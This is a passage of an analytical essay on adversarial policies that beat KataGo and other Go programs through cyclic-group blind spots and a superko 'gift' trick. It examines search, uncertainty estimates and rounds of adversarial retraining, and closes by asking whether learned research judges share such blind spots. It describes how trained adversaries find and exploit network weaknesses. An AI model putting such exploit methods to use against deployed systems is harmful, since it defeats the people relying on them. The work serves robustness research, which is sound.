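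The average loss from this error could be lower, because a ring that occurs in one game in 1,000 is on the board for only part of that game. If it is there for a quarter of the moves, the average loss falls to about 0.0012 nats. But KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. The capture of a 50-stone ring makes many of those predictions wrong at once, so the training signal is stronger than it would be from the game's result alone.

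### What changes at layer 26

The attack team also looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They used three pairs of boards. In each pair, one board had a complete ring and the other had a broken or incomplete ring, and the only difference between them was the colour of one or two stones or the position of one stone. One pair was constructed, one came from a human's game against KataGo, and one was adapted from a game by the adversary. The team ran the network on each board without search and compared its internal values.

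At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly between the boards across the whole 19 by 19 grid. Earlier layers had no comparable difference. The same channels stood out when the team compared this network with a later version that had trained on added ring positions. These channels behaved normally in a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards and moving a stone changed nothing important.

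So the network does respond to the ring itself, and training on rings changes the part of the network that responds. But the team warns that the channels at layer 26 may only pass on an earlier mistake, because the two versions of the network already differed markedly at around layers 21 and 22.

The study also doesn't show that these channels count liberties. Values that change across the entire board look more like an overall judgment, such as who is ahead, than a liberty count for one group. Their sign depended on whose turn it was, as expected of an evaluation from the point of view of the player to move. The difference was weaker in the pair where the ring was alive and KataGo was winning anyway, which also fits this reading.

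A stronger test would be to change the values in these channels and check whether the evaluation recovers, much as Du did to find where Leela Zero judges ladders. To test Wu's theory specifically, researchers could look for a running total that keeps growing as it goes round the ring.

### A program without convolutions

If passing totals between neighbours causes the error, a network that doesn't depend on neighbours might avoid it. A transformer is one such network, because attention in each layer lets every part of the board draw information directly from every other part. Wu declined to predict whether a transformer would do better.

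Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program much as KataGo was trained, but with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, in place of the convolutional network. Training the 16-layer network took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the error from games played by convolutional programs.

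The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation, but *Vision transformer*, the team's web page on the experiment, rates it level with the strongest professionals at 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying the Flying Dagger sequence, and won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid that sequence.

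The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, slightly below its win rate against ELF OpenGo. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a cyclic attack. The transformer misjudged cyclic groups even on an 11 by 11 board, where information has less distance to travel.

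In one game that the adversary won, it had built the inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed the ring around it at move 248. The transformer then captured the inner stones, but the adversary played back into the space and built a new inner group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks don't cause the vulnerability. Their experiment shows that a program can have this blind spot without convolutions, which counts against the first half of Wu's explanation. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the blind spot.

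The result also doesn't rule out repeated counting. Attention gives the network direct access to information about a distant empty point, but determining whether that point touches this group or another one still requires tracing which stones connect. A transformer could learn a shortcut for this that also fails on rings. The two kinds of network might also fail for different reasons, though the team thinks a shared cause is more likely.

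### Networks that mix the two designs

A network that combines the two designs gives a more encouraging result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. (This Wu is Tai-Lin Wu, not KataGo's author.) Both networks were trained on a million games by strong human players, because self-play training on the full board would have taken too much computation.

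For 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo, each network predicted which player would end up owning the ring. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predictions ran from −1 to 1, so predicting the wrong owner with certainty gives a squared error of 4, and predicting 0, which favors neither player, gives 1. An average of 1.07 could mean that the mixed network's predictions were near 0 for most rings, or that they were all at −1 or 1 and wrong for roughly a quarter of the rings.

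Each network then played the adversary 720 times from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.4% of games and the mixed one in 23.9%. The mixed network was also much better at predicting whether ladders work, which suggests that the transformer blocks help with patterns that stretch across the board.

This result is compatible with the vision transformer's 78% loss rate, because Ju and colleagues used a fixed adversary that had never trained against their network, while Tseng's team trained theirs to beat the transformer. A new adversary trained against the mixed network might find rings that it misjudges. The mixed network was also the stronger player in ordinary games, so some of its advantage may come from better play in general.

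KataGo has since switched to transformers. According to the project's update log, the first official release to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began using them for self-play in late August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. The log includes reports of better strength and efficiency but no results for cyclic groups.

### Self-play, shared mistakes or learning in general

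Convolutions are no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. Training against a copy of itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither copy uses, so it may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. If neither copy deliberately builds an outer wall around a ring, few training positions will contain a ring at risk of capture.

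When such a position occurs, its label may also be wrong. If the owner of a ring that should be captured still wins 90% of self-play games, the forecast with the lowest average penalty gives that player a 90% chance of winning, even though they should lose. Lowering the forecast from 99% to 90% reduces the penalty by about 0.14 nats per such position, or 0.00014 nats averaged over all positions if one in 1,000 is of this kind. That is about a thirtieth of the 0.0046 in the earlier calculation.

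Shared mistakes can't be the whole obstacle, however. Wu reported that KataGo's predictions for many rings changed dramatically within two months after the project set a small share of self-play games to start from ring positions. KataGo still played both sides of those games, so its mistakes still affected the labels, but the labels were evidently accurate enough to learn from once rings came up more often. A likely reason is that even a short search finds the capture when a ring is down to its last liberty, so some games end with the right result, and the network can then learn to recognise the danger earlier.

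The results from the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games also suggest that rarity matters more than shared mistakes. Strong human players can usually tell when a ring is in danger, so the network's training labels should contain this error much less often. Yet the network misjudged most of the rings in the test. This evidence is limited, because the network was small and the test covered only 24 games, but it suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the failure. Large rings in danger are rare in both human games and self-play games.

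The architecture could still affect how many examples a network needs. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that architecture and self-play could both contribute to the problem. If the architecture makes rings hard to represent, the network may learn only partial defences, such as avoiding rings in one corner, and self-play then does little to teach it a more general defence. The mixed network's better results fit the first part of this argument, but no one has yet trained mixed and convolutional networks through self-play and then trained a new adversary against each.

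Rarity alone can't explain the failure, which also depends on how the network learns. KataGo's public training run has produced about 106 million games since November 2020. At Wu's upper limit of 0.1%, about 106,000 of them would contain a relevant ring even if none were added on purpose. Wu told Go Magic that the two-headed dragon can fool people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. A network, he said, seems to need examples of many different combinations of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups. If so, the underlying problem is that deep learning generalises poorly from rare cases, and self-play makes it worse by keeping those cases rare.

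## Can deeper search or the program's own uncertainty reveal the error?

A network's misjudgment of rings would do little harm if the program detected the danger before choosing its move. It might do so by searching further ahead, or by identifying its evaluation as unreliable and choosing more carefully.

### How search corrects a wrong value

Search helps because positions that are hard to judge lead to ones that are easier to judge. KataGo misjudges a doomed ring that still has several liberties, but once White has captured 50 black stones, the network correctly rates White as ahead. If the search follows the fight that far, it averages the values of those later positions into the value of the move that allowed the capture.

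Chess players have long relied on deeper search to find errors in a program's evaluation. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) recounts a game from the 2004 world championship match, for which Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a line that a chess program rated as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let a program calculate for longer and found a decisive attack against the line.

Search doesn't always correct a wrong value. Zahavy and colleagues ran their own version of AlphaZero on two drawn chess positions of a type named after Roger Penrose, composed to confuse computers. The network predicted a win for White in both. Search corrected the first prediction to a draw but changed the second to a loss for White.

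Even after the search finds a capture, it can be slow to correct its evaluation. Suppose only one move saves Black's ring, but 2,000 visits to a different move have returned an average value of 0.98, or a 99% chance of winning. When the search finds White's capture, each further visit returns −0.98, and after about 50 of these the average falls to 0.93. Black's other moves are still valued at 0.98, so the search switches to one of those. Most of them don't protect the ring either, and the search has to find the capture again after each one.

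The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* avoid some of this repetition by reusing results for local patterns they have already solved. KataGo's *Releases* describes a more limited method that merges different move orders leading to the same position. Depending on the hardware and settings, merging added between nothing and almost 100 Elo points (a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games). It doesn't help in the example above, because Black has a stone in a different place each time and the full positions never match.

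### Why search often repeats the error

The network that misjudges the ring also scores the positions that the search reaches, and its policy guides which lines the search follows. Averaging lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, but if the network wrongly gives 99% at a thousand positions, the average is still 99%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the related point that, in training, the policy learns little from low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's initial preference.

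A large lead makes the problem worse. KataGo explores new moves more when the moves it has already tried turn out worse than expected, which doesn't happen if nearly every move seems to win by 100 points. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one user analysed a position from the adversary's games. The user found that KataGo gave every move on the board at least 50 visits out of 10,000, even though a setting that widens the analysis was off, and 50 visits aren't enough to read out a long fight.

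Another post in the thread argued that the network doesn't have to be right everywhere, because search can correct the remaining errors if the network has a concept roughly right. With rings, though, the network is often wrong until just before the capture, so the search has to cover nearly the whole fight itself.

### Sixteen positions that KataGo lost

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but this alone doesn't show that search improves KataGo's judgment. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives two other possible reasons. Deeper search makes KataGo harder for the adversary to predict, and it may also lead KataGo to build fewer rings. The paper compares the second reason to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they judge mushrooms poorly. Prediction clearly mattered, because an older version of the adversary won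 all its test games once its search modelled KataGo's search exactly.

To test KataGo's judgment directly, the team's Go expert chose ten positions from games in which this older adversary had beaten KataGo at 1,600 visits. Each was the last position from which KataGo could still win with best play, and the right and wrong moves were fairly clear-cut. The team then reran KataGo with more visits and noted whether its first choice won, lost or postponed the decision. They did the same for six positions where the capture came only three moves after the decisive move.

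| Visits | Ten positions: winning move | Postponing move | Losing move | Six three-move traps: winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Deeper search improves KataGo's play in these positions, but it takes about 300 times the original number of visits to get eight of the ten right. The improvement is not always steady. In one position, KataGo found the winning move at 50,000 visits, switched to a postponing move at 100,000, and returned to a winning one at 250,000.

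KataGo still failed the last of the three-move traps at a million visits and solved it only at 2.5 million. A board with 150 empty points allows about 3.4 million three-move sequences, so in that case the search was barely more efficient than trying every sequence.

The test also records only the chosen move, and a program can find the right move without evaluating the position correctly. Zahavy and colleagues report that Hedinn Steingrimsson, a chess grandmaster, saw this when he tested Leela Chess Zero on fortresses, positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. In many other cases the program missed the right move because it hadn't explored that move enough, and making it consider several of its top moves helped.

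### Longer traps

The older adversary trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits and learned to win from positions where the capture is more moves away.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* counts the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of the ring in 25 wins by each version of the adversary. The average was 6.36 moves for the older version and 8.36 for the final version in its games against KataGo at ten million visits. If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the older version's wins had a gap of only three moves, while all of the final version's wins had a gap of at least five.

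Part of the increase could be a selection effect. KataGo at ten million visits presumably escapes more of the short traps, so long traps make up a larger share of its losses. The team thinks this effect is small because the adversary still won about three-quarters of the games.

If the capture is two moves deeper and the right move gets a fifth of the visits at each step, the search needs 25 times as many visits to examine the capture equally often. The adversary doesn't have to search that far, because it has learned from experience which positions KataGo loses.

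The team then took five positions from random games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, again at its last chance to win, and gave it a billion visits for each. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. One such search would take more than four days on the home computer that needs an hour for ten million visits. The sample is small, and the positions are hard ones, since KataGo had already failed on them. But it lost 41 of its 50 games at a million visits, so such positions aren't rare against this opponent.

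Unlimited search would still find the right move in Go, because the program applies the exact rules and every line eventually ends in a real result. Systems such as MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, lack this guarantee because they plan with a learned model of the game. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) warns that such systems may plan through sequences that don't correspond to valid positions and become overconfident as a result. Thinking longer about a research idea has a similar limit if nobody runs an experiment.

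### A 50% forecast and a doubtful one

If deeper search takes too much computation to use everywhere, a program could save it for positions where its evaluation is unreliable, but the estimated winning chance doesn't identify those positions. The network may output 50% in a familiar endgame because Black won half of thousands of similar training games, or in an unfamiliar shape because it has learned nothing useful about who wins. Likewise, an evaluation of 99% may rest on a safe 60-point lead or on a misjudged ring.

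If the result is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its average is v, then its variance is 1 − v². At v = 0.98, the variance is about 0.04. The value output therefore already determines how uncertain the result appears, but it doesn't measure how far v may be from the truth. A second number is needed to estimate that error.

KataGo also predicts the final score, but that prediction and its value estimate can be wrong at the same time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that in the games the first adversary won through early passing, KataGo predicted a win by 134.5 points on average after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86 points.

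Lowering a program's estimated chance of winning whenever it has a ring wouldn't fix the problem either. A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* points out that a network that hasn't learned a concept makes errors in both directions. KataGo sometimes treats a doomed ring as safe, and sometimes fails to capture an opponent's ring when it could.

### KataGo's estimate of its own error

Since version 1.12.0, KataGo has reported two numbers, rawStWrError for the winning chance and rawStScoreError for the score, which its release notes describe as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position. "St" stands for short-term. The network learns to predict how far its current evaluation will differ from a weighted average of the search's evaluations over this move and the next few.

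KataGo uses these predictions when it averages evaluations during search, giving less weight to those with a large expected error. It also explores more where the values it has found vary widely. Both methods make sense in an ordinary fight, where the evaluation may swing by 30 percentage points within a few moves.

KataGo's uncertainty estimates are less promising for rings because they are trained against its own later evaluations. Suppose the network gives Black 99%, and the searches over the next six moves give 99%, 98% and 99% before the ring dies 30 moves later. The short-term error is tiny, so this example trains the network to predict little uncertainty. The values within each search also barely vary, so neither signal gives KataGo a reason to search further.

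The signal might still work in some cases. Training games include a few rings that get captured, and the evaluation sometimes swings before the end, so the network could learn that such shapes are unpredictable. There seems to be no published test of either signal on cyclic positions. Such a test could use the edited pairs of boards with complete and broken rings. If the predicted error were much higher for the complete rings, it would be a useful warning even if the evaluation stayed wrong.

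### Searching for misjudged positions

Newer work uses uncertainty or likely errors to decide which positions a program should train on. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess search that favors moves leading to positions the network badly misjudges over the objectively best moves, so that the next round of training can correct those misjudgments. The paper's main example is three consecutive positions from a self-play game. Ordinary search would have avoided the second position, and the network's evaluation is close to correct only at the third.

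That error is easy to expose because the network evaluates the position accurately one move later. An error about a ring is much harder for the method to expose, because KataGo's evaluation can stay wrong for most of the moves leading to the capture.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* starts extra games from positions with a high Label Change Rate, which measures how often the winner changes when the program plays on from the same position again. If one side wins a fraction p of these games, two games have different winners with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when p is 0.5 and about 2% when p is 0.99. The measure therefore finds positions whose outcome is uncertain in self-play. It would miss a doomed ring of stones that both copies of the program evaluate as safe, because the same side would keep winning.

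*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* proposes an explicit measure of uncertainty that would let a Go program reject overconfident evaluations without much search. The measure would help with rings only if it responds to a shape that hardly ever appears in training.

### What agreement between programs is worth

A second program could check the first without relying on the first program's own uncertainty estimate, but the check is less useful the more errors the programs share. Suppose three programs each misjudge one position in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would misjudge the same position once in a billion positions. If they shared half their errors, this would happen about once in 2,000 positions, so adding two programs would only halve the risk.

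Go programs seem to share their misjudgment of rings almost completely. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge the same positions as KataGo, and a transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues has the weakness too. Programs also shared a failure on problem 120 until Wu trained KataGo on it.

Disagreement can still be informative even when the dissenting network is weak. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that in the passing games, the first adversary's network predicted the final score with a typical error of under 2 points, compared with about 223 points for KataGo. The adversary's network was much weaker at Go, but it had trained on games that ended this way.

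However, this network would be nearly useless for detecting KataGo's errors in general. In normal games it would constantly disagree with KataGo, usually because the network was wrong. The team also had to find a way to beat KataGo before they could train the network.

### Teams of different players

Zahavy and colleagues tried to create useful disagreement. They trained a team of ten chess players using one network that takes the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 aims only to win. The others also earn a bonus for putting their pieces on different squares from their most similar teammate. The bonus is proportional to 1 − (d/ℓ)³, where d is the distance between the two players' average placements and ℓ is the distance the designers want. Players gain by becoming more different until they reach that distance. Beyond it, they gain by becoming more similar, which keeps them from playing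 badly just to be original.

In matches against an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games, player 0 scored 54.3%. Picking a suitable player for each opening raised the score to 57.2%, an advantage of about 50 Elo points over the ordinary AlphaZero. But that choice was based on each player's average results in hundreds of other games from the same opening, and no such record exists for a new position.

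The puzzle tests come closer to the problem of an unfamiliar position. Each player searched separately, and a rule then chose among them using their values and visit counts. With the main training setup and 100 million search steps per position, the team's results on five puzzle sets ranged from 0.6% worse than player 0 to 9.2% better. The team would have solved considerably more puzzles if the rule had always chosen a player who had found the solution.

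The researchers also tried choosing a player before search, using either the network's raw value or the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the moves. Neither did better than always using player 0. Entropy is a natural measure of indecision, so this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a network's uncertainty without search.

Choosing the most optimistic player after the search is risky. If one player's search misses a threat and returns a value of 99%, while another's finds it and returns 95%, the rule picks the first player. The rule that did best in the chess matches, which was also used for most of the puzzles, partly guards against this by picking the least optimistic player among those whose values are close to the highest.

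The mixed team solved more puzzles than its best player did with the same number of separate searches, so diversity helped beyond giving the program more attempts. Even three separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero solved more together than one did alone, so programs trained the same way don't share all their errors.

But the bonus rewards players for placing their pieces differently, and players who do so can still share a misjudgment. Nobody appears to have trained a team like this for Go and tested it on cyclic groups. If nine players rated a cyclic group as safe and one rated it as dead, the disagreement would be a good reason to investigate, but someone would still have to read out the fight to learn which was right.

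## Does training on the failures remove them?

Deeper search and uncertainty estimates both rely on a network that has learned the wrong thing about rings. A more direct repair is to retrain the network on the positions it gets wrong. KataGo's developer has done this since 2022, and other researchers have tried it more intensively. The retrained programs soon beat the attacks they had practised against, but newly trained adversaries still found ways to win.

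### KataGo practises on rings

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from handwritten positions based on the adversary's strategy. Online players kept finding other configurations, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

Tseng and colleagues report that this was enough to stop the original adversary, which had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. Wang's team then resumed training the adversary against KataGo's May 2023 network. This took about 1,150 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), roughly 4% of what KataGo's own training had used by then. After the extra training, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

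Tseng's team trained the adversary further against networks from later in 2023. The adversary then won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had made many other shapes ineffective.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and by May the same adversary won only 3% of games at 4,096 visits. The team then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network. It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring, and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the network, and the win rate was still rising when the team stopped.

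By then, KataGo had been trained on ring attacks for well over a year. This had worked against each ring attack in the training data, but an attack with a larger ring was different enough to beat KataGo.

### The gift attack

Training on rings also did not help with other kinds of mistakes. Tseng's team took a version of the original adversary from before it had learned to attack rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. The adversary found a trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in return.

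The trick depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. Suppose KataGo is White and has a single stone that Black is threatening. White adds a second stone next to it, although Black can capture both. After Black captures the pair, White's natural reply is to capture the stone Black just played. But that would restore the board to how it stood before White added the second stone, so the rule forbids it. The adversary, playing Black, arranges the position so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life, a large loss for White.

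KataGo trained under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. The gift would be pointless even without the rule, because recapturing would only return White to the earlier position. A plausible explanation is that superko almost never changes which move is best, so a network can predict nearly every game well while ignoring it.

The adversary won 91% of its games against the network searching at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which the team estimates this network becomes superhuman. It did less well against deeper search, as expected for a mistake that is punished within a few moves. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions. After Wu added examples to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

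### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried more intensive training, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training games, over 200 times the share Wu initially gave to ring positions. The rest were ordinary self-play games, which were meant to preserve the victim's general strength.

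The victims learned quickly, and in the first round their progress levelled off after 14 GPU-days. At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against, and later victims also performed well against the adversaries from earlier rounds. But their win rates rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that played very weak Go.

After nine rounds of defence, the team trained the adversary one last time. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

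The team also trained two adversaries that had never played the victims from earlier rounds. One exploits a shape called a bamboo joint, two parallel pairs of stones separated by a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other and the pairs stay connected. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring that includes several of these joints, then surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, as it should in almost any normal game, but here the connecting stone fills the ring's last liberty and the ring is captured. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many loose enemy stones nearby.

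The other new adversary passes for its first few moves and then builds a different kind of ring. The table gives the main results against retrained programs. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was built on, with the computation used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation |
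|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 KataGo | Retrained original | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 KataGo | Ring with a fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 KataGo | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Final nine-round victim | Last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Final nine-round victim | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
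| Final nine-round victim | Opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The intensive training may also have weakened the program's ordinary play. With both sides at 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Some of that decline could have other causes, because the team switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the experiment simple.

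### Learning a concept or learning examples

The adversaries from the nine rounds all attacked rings, but they varied the group inside. One built a very large inner group, others included a ko, and the last tended to build a small diamond. A human can defend against all of these in the same way, by capturing the inner group before the opponent captures the ring. The inner groups have few liberties and can't be defended well, so an amateur who sees the danger can do this almost every time.

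Tseng and colleagues use this comparison to define one kind of robustness. A program lacks it if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at moments chosen by an all-knowing observer, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. None of the retrained programs meets this standard. The definition distinguishes these losses from ordinary defeats by a stronger player, where an amateur taking over wouldn't help.

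What the victims learned seems to cover many positions within one version of the attack but to carry over poorly to versions that a person would treat as the same. If a victim had learned the human idea in the first round, changing the inner group afterwards should have made little difference. The victims also hadn't just memorised positions, because they won new games against the adversaries they had practised on.

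In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, Wu explained why adding examples might never cover every case. Races to capture vary in their liberties and eyes, whether there is a ko, and whether they involve two groups or three or four, and each factor multiplies the number of cases. Wu expects that even a network with a lot of practice will fail on some combination when the ring is large enough.

Some of these races are surely hard for anyone, but the retrained programs lost mostly in easy positions, so the number of possible races can't be the whole explanation. The programs also needed examples of cases that a beginner could work out from the rules.

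### Could enough attacks be enough?

There is a good case that the repairs were working but didn't go far enough. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Once someone has found an attack, defending against it takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks may make it fully robust.

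The retrained programs were also harder to beat when they searched more. The bamboo-joint adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, and the win rate of the adversary that opens with passes fell from 91% to 5%. By contrast, the original adversary still won 72% of games against the 2022 network at ten million visits. The highest win rate in the table for an adversary against a retrained program at 65,536 visits is 56%.

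*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, says that attacks on the defended programs needed more training computation than attacks on the undefended KataGo. That is true of the last adversary in the nine-round series, which took 7,337 GPU-days in all, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. It is less clear for the others. The gift adversary took 1,865 GPU-days in total, but it didn't have to beat deep search. The larger-ring adversary took 3,671, but most of that was training it had inherited. An attacker who already has a good adversary can adapt it with much less computation than it took to train the first one.

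At the average compute used per round in the nine rounds, 100 more would take about 60,000 GPU-days, nearly one and a half times as much as the entire training of the May 2024 network. That is a lot of compute for a volunteer project, but a large company could supply it. Nobody knows whether 100 more rounds would be enough to remove the failures, or whether the resulting network would still play strong Go.

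The team mainly proposes finding attacks more efficiently, so that the same resources produce a larger and more varied collection. This would take more than computing power, since training an adversary still needs close supervision. At one stage the gift adversary learned to prolong games with endless ko fights, and 59% of games reached the move limit. It stopped only after the researchers scored such games as worse than any normal loss.

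They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of one program, and using defences that update the program during an attack. Such defences would let a program learn from a loss before the next game, as a human player does.

### Restarting from the program's own mistakes

All these repairs needed a person or an adversary to find the failures first. Newer methods try to find them during self-play. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start half of the training games from positions where the program's evaluation disagreed strongly with the result. They measure this disagreement, which they call regret, as follows:

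regret = average of (V − z)² from the position to the end of the game

V is the search's value for the move it chose, and z is the final result. The program keeps a list of high-regret positions and updates each one's regret after replaying it. Another network ranks positions by likely regret, including some that the search examined but that never came up in the game.

The researchers tested the method on a 9 by 9 board with a network that had almost stopped improving. Before the extra training, the network won 69.3% of games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. Regret-guided training raised this to 78.2%. The same amount of ordinary self-play gave 70.2%, and restarting from past positions chosen at random gave 69.2%.

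One position in the list, from a separate run, needed a seki, a standoff in which neither side can safely capture the other. The program's win rate rose from 47% to over 90% from that position, and from 47% to 85% from another with the same structure. So training can carry over to a similar position, although these two were very alike.

The method could help with rings if self-play games sometimes include the capture of one. Suppose the search gives Black a value of 0.98 for 30 moves, the ring is captured, and the search then gives the correct value of −1 for the remaining 50 moves. The squared error is 3.92 for each of the first 30 moves and zero afterwards. The regret is the average over all 80 moves, about 1.47, which makes the position at the start of the sequence a strong candidate for practice.

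Suppose both copies overlook the capture in the replay and Black wins. The result now agrees with the evaluation, so the new game's regret is close to zero. With the settings Tsai and colleagues used, the stored regret is the average of the old and new values, which halves it to about 0.74. The chance of choosing a position is proportional to the tenth power of its regret, so this one becomes about 1,000 times less likely to be chosen again, even though the program repeated the mistake.

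The published tests don't show how often this would happen. They include no games on the full board and none against a trained adversary, and a 9 by 9 board is too small for the rings used to beat KataGo.

The KataGo project's work on small boards suggests that training on varied positions helps a lot but does not remove every error. Its *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* was trained for several months on games that began from many different positions. Wu told Go Magic that these included many positions KataGo had misjudged. The network became much stronger on 9x9, but it is still easy to find side variations where its estimate of who will win is uncertain, at about 70% for one player.

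### The newest networks

The attacks on KataGo described so far all targeted networks from May 2024 or earlier. That month the project introduced a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng's team left out because they would have had to adapt their software. According to KataGo's update log, another very strong, large network joined self-play in April 2026. In September, soon after the first transformers joined self-play, the developers wrote in the log that these networks were probably not yet as strong as they should be because of training problems.

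Apparently nobody has published an attack on any of these newer networks. In March 2026, before the switch to transformers, Wu said that KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on this kind of position.

Switching to a transformer probably didn't fix the weakness by itself, since Tseng's own transformer also lost to rings. But that program wasn't trained on added ring positions, whereas KataGo's transformers come from a project that has been adding them for years. KataGo's transformers could be considerably more robust, but ordinary strength ratings can't show whether they are, because those ratings come from games against other KataGo networks.

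A successful new attack would be informative, but a failed one would be harder to interpret. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. In the nine-round experiment, the victims from rounds five, six and eight looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. The last adversary later beat all three, even when they searched deeply.

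## Does the argument from Go to research judgment hold?

Go programs train on exact rules and clear results, yet no published defence has produced one known to be free of blind spots. This suggests an argument about AI systems that learn to judge research:

1. A system can learn research taste as a prediction from feedback.
2. Go gave this kind of learning nearly ideal conditions.
3. Blind spots survived there anyway.
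4. Feedback about research is scarcer, slower and noisier.
5. New research directions are unfamiliar by definition.

The conclusion is that learned research taste will sometimes be confidently wrong about new directions.

The Go record supports the third premise, but the other four need qualification. Together, the premises make it likely that a learned research judge will have blind spots. They don't show how common these blind spots will be, or that the errors will be as extreme as KataGo's 99% estimates. The case is stronger when someone uses the judge to pick the best of many ideas, because picking the top score favours ideas the judge overrates.

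### What the feedback measures

The best evidence that a system can learn taste from feedback comes from Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The models became much better at this, even on papers published after the training period.

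These judges learned to predict citations. A citation count reflects how other researchers used a paper, much as a Go label reflects how copies of the program played from a position. If a whole field wrongly believes that a method can't work, a paper proposing it gets few citations because nobody builds on it. A judge that gives the paper a low score has then predicted correctly. The training data also contains only finished papers, so it leaves out abandoned projects, which a judge of research directions most needs to recognise.

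Other labels have similar problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and counts the one that experienced researchers preferred as the right answer. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still share every misjudgment those researchers have in common.

### When intuition deserves trust

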